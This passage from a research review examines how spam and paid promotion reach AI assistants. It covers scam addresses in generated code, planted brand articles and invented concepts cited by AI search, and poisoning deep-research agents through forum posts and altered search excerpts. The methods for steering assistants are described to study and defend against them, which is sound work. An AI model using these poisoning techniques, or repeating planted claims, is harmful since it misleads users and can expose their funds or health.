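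Graf and colleagues propose that extraction programs treat comments separately from the main text, either dropping them or filtering them more strictly. The extraction program Trafilatura can already drop comments, but it includes them by default, as its *Core functions* documentation page shows. Turning off both comments and tables usually makes extraction faster, according to Trafilatura's usage guide.

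Dropping every comment would also discard text that many developers want. On forums and question-and-answer sites, the comments are the content, and *ReScraper* (2026) penalizes an extraction program for omitting them. *SWEb* (2024), a corpus of Scandinavian web pages, deliberately includes comments on blogs and news articles too. A compromise would be to keep forum discussions and drop comments under articles, but this could still let in spam because XRumer was built to post on forums as well.

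Developers could also use provenance, meaning information about where a text came from, to give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. Applying this to the whole page would penalize a good article for having an open comment form, so it would work better to give less weight only to the comments.

A third proposal is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Like holding back a copy of Wikipedia, this would give moderators time to act. It would do little on abandoned blogs, which nobody moderates, so spam can stay up for years.

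Website owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post, and flag repetitive comments. WordPress appeared on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter WordPress defaults could protect many sites at once.

None of these measures applies to a page the attacker owns, such as an article on a link seller's blog, where the planted claim is part of the main text.

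## Audits of deployed assistants

When an assistant recommends a bad product, the recommendation may come from its model's training data or from a page it just retrieved. The answer looks the same either way, but a recommendation learned in training can persist after the original page is gone.

Auditors can switch search off to distinguish spam an assistant learned in training from spam it retrieved, since the answer then has to come from the model or the prompt. They can also invent a name, check that no assistant recognizes it, and publish pages about it. An assistant that then repeats the pages' details must have retrieved them. Publication dates also help, since a model whose training data ends in June can't have learned from a page published in August.

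These methods work less well for established brands, which a model may have learned about in training and may also look up when answering. Its training can also influence what it looks up.

### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token on pump.fun, a trading site with no official trading API. The script sent the user's private wallet key to a server run by thieves, who took about $2,500 within 30 minutes. They had posted documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Medium, Stack Exchange and other sites, much as comment spammers post on other people's pages.

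Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, measured how often models produce such addresses without searching the web. They started with two industry blocklists and found 28,570 scam pages that still loaded. Language models read these pages and wrote programming requests that the content might seem useful for. Four models then wrote code for the requests, and the researchers counted a program as malicious if any of three security services flagged an address in it.

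About 4.2% of the programs were malicious. The rate for everyday programming is probably much lower, because every request came from a scam page.

The researchers then selected 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The table shows the percentage of malicious results.

| Model | All requests | Requests that named no scam address | Completed programs only |
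|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9 | 13.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3 | 35.7 | 37.8 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6 | 47.0 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3 | 48.8 | 47.9 |

A quarter of the requests mentioned a scam site, so a model could have copied the address from the request. Leaving those requests out barely changes the results, so copying can't be the main explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused 40% of the requests. Among completed programs, its rate did not differ significantly from GPT-5's.

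Some of the malicious addresses were on neither blocklist, and the maintainers of one list have since added 62 of the sites. Chen and colleagues conclude that scam pages have contaminated training data on a large scale. That is the most likely explanation, but a model can also make up a plausible address that a scammer has registered. Searching an open corpus for the addresses and testing a model trained on it would help distinguish the two explanations.

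General safety filters caught few of the malicious programs, presumably because the code looks normal. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check every address reduced its rate from 50% to 29%. The researchers recommend automatically checking every address with security services like the three in the study before the user sees the code. That would have caught the 62 sites, which the services flagged before the blocklist included them.

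Memorized advertising is harder to study in a finished assistant. Lee and colleagues and DFRLab found models that reproduced advertisements and a paid press release, but those models had no instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may make a model less likely to reproduce such text while leaving what it learned intact.

### Preferences among brands

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. They then sent the questions to ChatGPT and Gemini again through the companies' APIs, which show what the models search for. They also turned search off and asked the same models which brands they would recommend.

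In the repeated runs, ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had just returned. But in 46% of the cases where it named a brand that the question had not mentioned, none of the cited pages named that brand.

This 46% could overstate or understate how much ChatGPT relied on memory. ChatGPT retrieved an average of 26 pages per question and cited three, so it may have read some of the names on pages it didn't cite. It may also have remembered some brands that the cited pages mentioned. Comparing brands with equal support in the cited pages gives better evidence. Among these, the odds that ChatGPT named a brand were 5.8 times as high if it had also recommended that brand with search off.

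Memory also influenced what ChatGPT searched for. If it had recommended a brand for a question with search off, it included that brand in its search terms 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. What an assistant learned in training can therefore change which pages it retrieves.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models descriptions of five products and either showed or hid the brand names. Showing the names changed the rankings two to three times as much as asking again did. In another version, the prompt stated that the names had been assigned at random and meant nothing. The same description still reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

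A model may favor or avoid a brand name for reasons other than spam. Spectrum fell by 33 percentage points when ChatGPT could see its name, but Spectrum is a cable company and many of the questions concerned fiber, so the model may have been using accurate knowledge. The study can't show whether a preference came from advertising, news or honest reviews. The pretraining experiments with planted brand claims can identify the cause, but they used far smaller models.

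Chen and Koudas repeated the study with 55 questions about a niche type of business software. With search off, ChatGPT's model named each of the small vendors they tracked in only 2% to 16% of its answers, compared with 61% to 72% for the large internet providers. The odds of ChatGPT naming a vendor were about 40 times as high when its answer cited a page from an independent site that named the vendor. For internet providers, the odds were about four times as high. Little-known companies seem to have the most to gain from getting other sites to mention them. But the models were small versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and larger ones may be able to name more of the vendors without search.

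### Paying to appear in answers

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing content so that AI assistants cite it or recommend its subject. Like SEO, it can be honest or deceptive, and some of the usual advice seems to be useless. Chen and Koudas found that pages with an FAQ section received 18% more citations than pages without one, but only because popular sites use FAQ sections more often. Among pages on the same site, the sections made no significant difference. Pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched users' questions did receive more citations.

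Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, followed paid articles in China from the accounts that published them to the answers that cited them. They ordered two articles promoting a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. One account on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, and one on the news platform 360kuai published them. The researchers used these accounts to find others:

1. They collected an account's articles and had a language model pick out the names of likely clients from the titles.
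2. They searched the platforms for the distinctive names, leaving out well-known brands that ordinary people write about.
3. They accepted an account that the search turned up if it had been active since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. It might promote several clients, share a title with another account promoting the same client, or post about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
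4. They repeated the process with the accepted accounts until searches found few new ones.

They also searched Baijiahao, the search company Baidu's publishing platform. In total, they accepted 3,755 accounts and collected the articles from 2,016 of them. After they removed 31 genuine news outlets, 1,985 accounts remained, with 466,357 articles that the researchers classified as paid promotion.

Only the two ordered articles are known to be paid. About 11% of the other articles name an identified client in the title, and the researchers inferred the status of the rest from the title's format and wording or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

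The test of the accounts is weaker. Of 72 hand-labeled accounts, 65 belonged to the network. The rule accepted 60 of these and five of the other seven, so 92.3% of the accounts it accepted were correct, compared with 90.3% if it had accepted all 72. The rule may also combine accounts from competing vendors, since two vendors can work for the same client. However, the researchers estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that searching for client names could reach.

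Among articles for clients that were not nationally known, 96% promoted legitimate types of goods and services, most often consumer goods (36%), health products (17%) and financial services (14%). Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly promotions for gambling, pornography and other illicit trade.

The accounts had few followers (a median of nine on Bilibili), so the articles depended on search engines and assistants to find them. The operators published on platforms that assistants already search, so unlike older link sellers, they did not need expired domains. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, the share of articles that ranked or recommended products rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. One title pattern, a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

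### How often assistants cited the network

Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants for recommendations in nine product categories that the network promoted, usually three times each. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. They used three definitions of a network page:

- Under the strict definition, a network account wrote the page. These pages made up 4.5% of the total.
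- The extended definition adds copies on other sites, identified by their titles or bylines, for a total of 7.2%.
- The broad definition adds every page that names the client, for a total of 20%. It includes genuine news and reviews, so it is an upper limit.

A second set of questions measured how often the answers named the network's clients. It covered 14 clients with long campaigns and compared each with a leading brand in the same category. The table gives percentages for both sets of questions.

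| Assistant | Network pages, strict | Network pages, extended | Network pages, broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18 | 22 | 38 | 46 | 76 |
| Metaso | 5 | 8 | 25 | – | – |
| Gemini | 2 | 4 | 18 | 64 | 79 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 16 | 43 | 62 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0 | 2 | 15 | 38 | 67 |
| 360 AI Search | 1 | 7 | 15 | 74 | 64 |
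| Google AI Mode | 0 | 5 | 13 | 57 | 62 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2 | 3 | 13 | 59 | 71 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 2 | 5 | 36 | 64 |

Wenxin cited the network most, largely because it often cites Baijiahao, which belongs to the same company. The estimate for ChatGPT depends entirely on what counts as a citation of the network. None of the pages ChatGPT cited came from a known network account or matched a network article, but 16% named one of the network's clients.

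Across eight assistants, 52% of 334 answers named the client and 68% named the leading brand. With only 14 questions, the difference could be chance.

These figures show an association but can't show how much the campaigns achieved. The figures for leading brands indicate how often assistants name a prominent company, but not how often they would have named the clients without the articles. Some clients also have real customers and independent press coverage. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when a cited page named it and 15% of the time otherwise, but a well-known client is more likely to appear in both the answers and the cited pages.

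The researchers found no relationship between how many articles a client had and how often it appeared in answers. One might expect such a relationship if the campaigns were the main cause. Clients in categories such as exam preparation appeared in at least 79% of answers, while those in categories such as cat food appeared in at most 17%. Wenxin cited the network far more than any other assistant but named the clients less often than four of the other seven, though the two sets of figures come from different questions.

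Many of the network's articles rank road-bike makers as "one king and four queens" and name a client as the king. Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three runs and cited a network article in one of them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The phrase is distinctive enough to help trace the claim, somewhat as an invented name would, but the researchers couldn't determine who used it first.

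### An invented concept

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether publishing a page changes the answers AI search tools give. They made up a "Cactus Gravity Protocol" that supposedly reduced cavitation (bubbles forming in a liquid) in fuel tanks by 94.7%. After checking that ten AI search tools had no information about it, they published articles about it on nine platforms that those tools often cite.

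Eight of the ten tools cited the articles within seven days. Only three cited the team's articles on whether AI will replace junior programmers, and three cited those about an invented keyboard. The tools already had plenty of other pages to cite on the programming question, and many real products to choose from when a shopper asks about keyboards. The three topics also differed in other ways, so this competition may not fully explain the results.

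In a follow-up test, the team invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a photography project, and at least one tool cited the articles on nine of them. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread.

Tools sometimes cited an article without using its claims. Once a tool had started citing articles about the invented protocol, the articles' made-up details appeared in 32% of its answers on average, compared with under 5% for the programming question and the keyboard.

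The choice of platform mattered a great deal. In all five comparisons, one article on a frequently cited platform appeared in an answer before a similar one on a rarely cited platform. The rarely cited platforms needed at least 20 articles to get any response. Forty articles on the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations in a week. A link seller's network of private blogs may therefore be less useful for GEO than a few accounts on popular platforms.

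Liu and colleagues also paid a vendor $14 to promote a fictitious research method. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 articles on five platforms. An hour later, Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This single purchase can't show how often such services work.

These experiments provide better evidence of causation than Tang and colleagues could, because the details did not exist before the articles. But the experiments mostly concern subjects with no competing pages. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that a researcher created a fake deodorant brand and ChatGPT recommended it over existing brands, which suggests that an invented product can sometimes succeed despite competition.

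### Peptide sellers on Reddit

In May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were secretly spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up the posts (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Some peptides are gray-market compounds, so a bad recommendation could harm someone's health.

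The moderators' account is good evidence that companies are trying this, but not that it works. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) simulated the tactic for assistants that run many searches and write a long report. For 176 questions, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The same few pages often appeared for different questions on a topic, so a spammer doesn't need to guess what a user will ask.

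The researchers avoided posting anything on the real web by altering search results before the assistant received them. They added as few as 13 words of promotion to one page's short excerpt. When the search returned that page, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the promoted item. In a test based on 460 questions about supplements, changing one page led the assistant to recommend a fake compound about 10% of the time.

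The test assumes that the promotion stays online, but a moderator might delete it or readers might vote it down. Leaving out all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, because people often use forums to discuss products and side effects that no official page covers.

### Manipulation or a lack of better pages

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), whom Tang and colleagues cite, argue that chatbots repeat Kremlin disinformation because of data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages, rather than because someone has manipulated them. An assistant asked about such a subject cites whatever pages exist. If they are right, writing better pages would help more than hunting for manipulators.

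Some of the commercial evidence fits this explanation. The invented protocol had no competition and did much better than the article on programmers. Small software vendors, which few sites discuss, depended heavily on being named in a cited page.

Data voids are a weaker explanation for the road-bike case, because people write a great deal about bicycles. The explanation also doesn't account well for which of the network's clients the assistants named. If a lack of alternatives were the main cause, clients should do best in categories without a dominant brand, but assistants named the client in 47% of answers in those categories and 54% in the others. However, the lack of a dominant brand is only a rough sign that good pages are scarce.

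Both explanations could be true, since a seller has good reason to choose a subject that few others write about. Hundreds of accounts using the same titles are good evidence of deliberate promotion, but they don't show why the assistant used their articles. It may have found nothing better. An experiment could separate the two effects by adding independent pages on some subjects, removing promotional pages on others, and comparing the answers.

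### Google's rules and Chinese enforcement

Google extended its spam policies to AI answers in 2026, but the extension is difficult to enforce at the source. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) explains why, citing research from Cornell Tech. One promotional comment in a real discussion is hard to find, and removing the whole page from search results would also remove the honest comments.

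The rule may also do little to keep a page out of ChatGPT's answers, even if it lowers the page's position on Google. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches.

China's rules focus on disclosure. Its Advertising Law requires ads to be recognizable as ads, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this requirement to online articles that promote a product without a label. An unlabeled paid article breaks the rule even if everything in it is true. Under Google's policy, a violation depends on whether someone tried to manipulate the results.

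Enforcement in China increased in 2026. On March 15, a consumer-rights program on national television showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April, and in September it described malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

The number of Bilibili accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall after the broadcast, but the articles changed. The share of titles with rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles built around a buyer's question became more common. In the first days of September, the road-bike campaign switched abruptly to other formats, including articles warning readers not to trust rankings. The timing suggests a response to the regulator, but the clients may have ordered something different.

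A filter for ranked lists would miss much of the newer material. Tang and colleagues recommend looking for coordinated accounts instead, and having assistants count a group of coordinated pages as one source. Liu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to very new pages from sites where anyone can post, though this would also discount reports from honest users who are the first to describe a problem with a product.

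### From search results to training data

Articles written for retrieval are ordinary public pages, so a crawler can save them for a future training corpus. They may also pass quality filters more easily than older spam. The articles by Liu and colleagues had short paragraphs, questions with answers, statistics and references, because earlier research suggested that AI search tools favor these features. DCLM's classifier, trained partly on forum answers, is likely to give high scores to a similar style.

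Other steps would keep many of the articles out of a corpus. Crawlers can't save text that a page loads with a script, English corpora exclude Chinese pages, and deduplication removes close copies. If each of the network's 466,357 articles were 1,100 tokens long, they would total about 510 million tokens, a tiny part of a corpus of several trillion.

However, that text is concentrated on a few hundred brands. The bicycle maker alone had 1,185 articles. About 900 would match the amount of text planted for each pair of products in the pretraining experiment on preferences, although the planted text did not have to pass any filters.

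None of these audits traced articles from search results into a corpus. Liu and colleagues explicitly excluded training data from their study, and Tang and colleagues followed the network's articles only as far as the assistants' answers. DFRLab's work on the Pravda network shows how researchers could trace them. Researchers could look for the articles in Common Crawl and in filtered corpora, then ask successive versions of a model about the brands with search turned off.

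Chen and Koudas suggest a reason for companies to want their brands in training data. ChatGPT often adds brands it learned in training to its search queries, and the searches then return more pages about those brands. If a model learns about a brand from promotional articles, its searches could therefore be more likely to retrieve the brand's other promotional articles. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not change what any model had learned.
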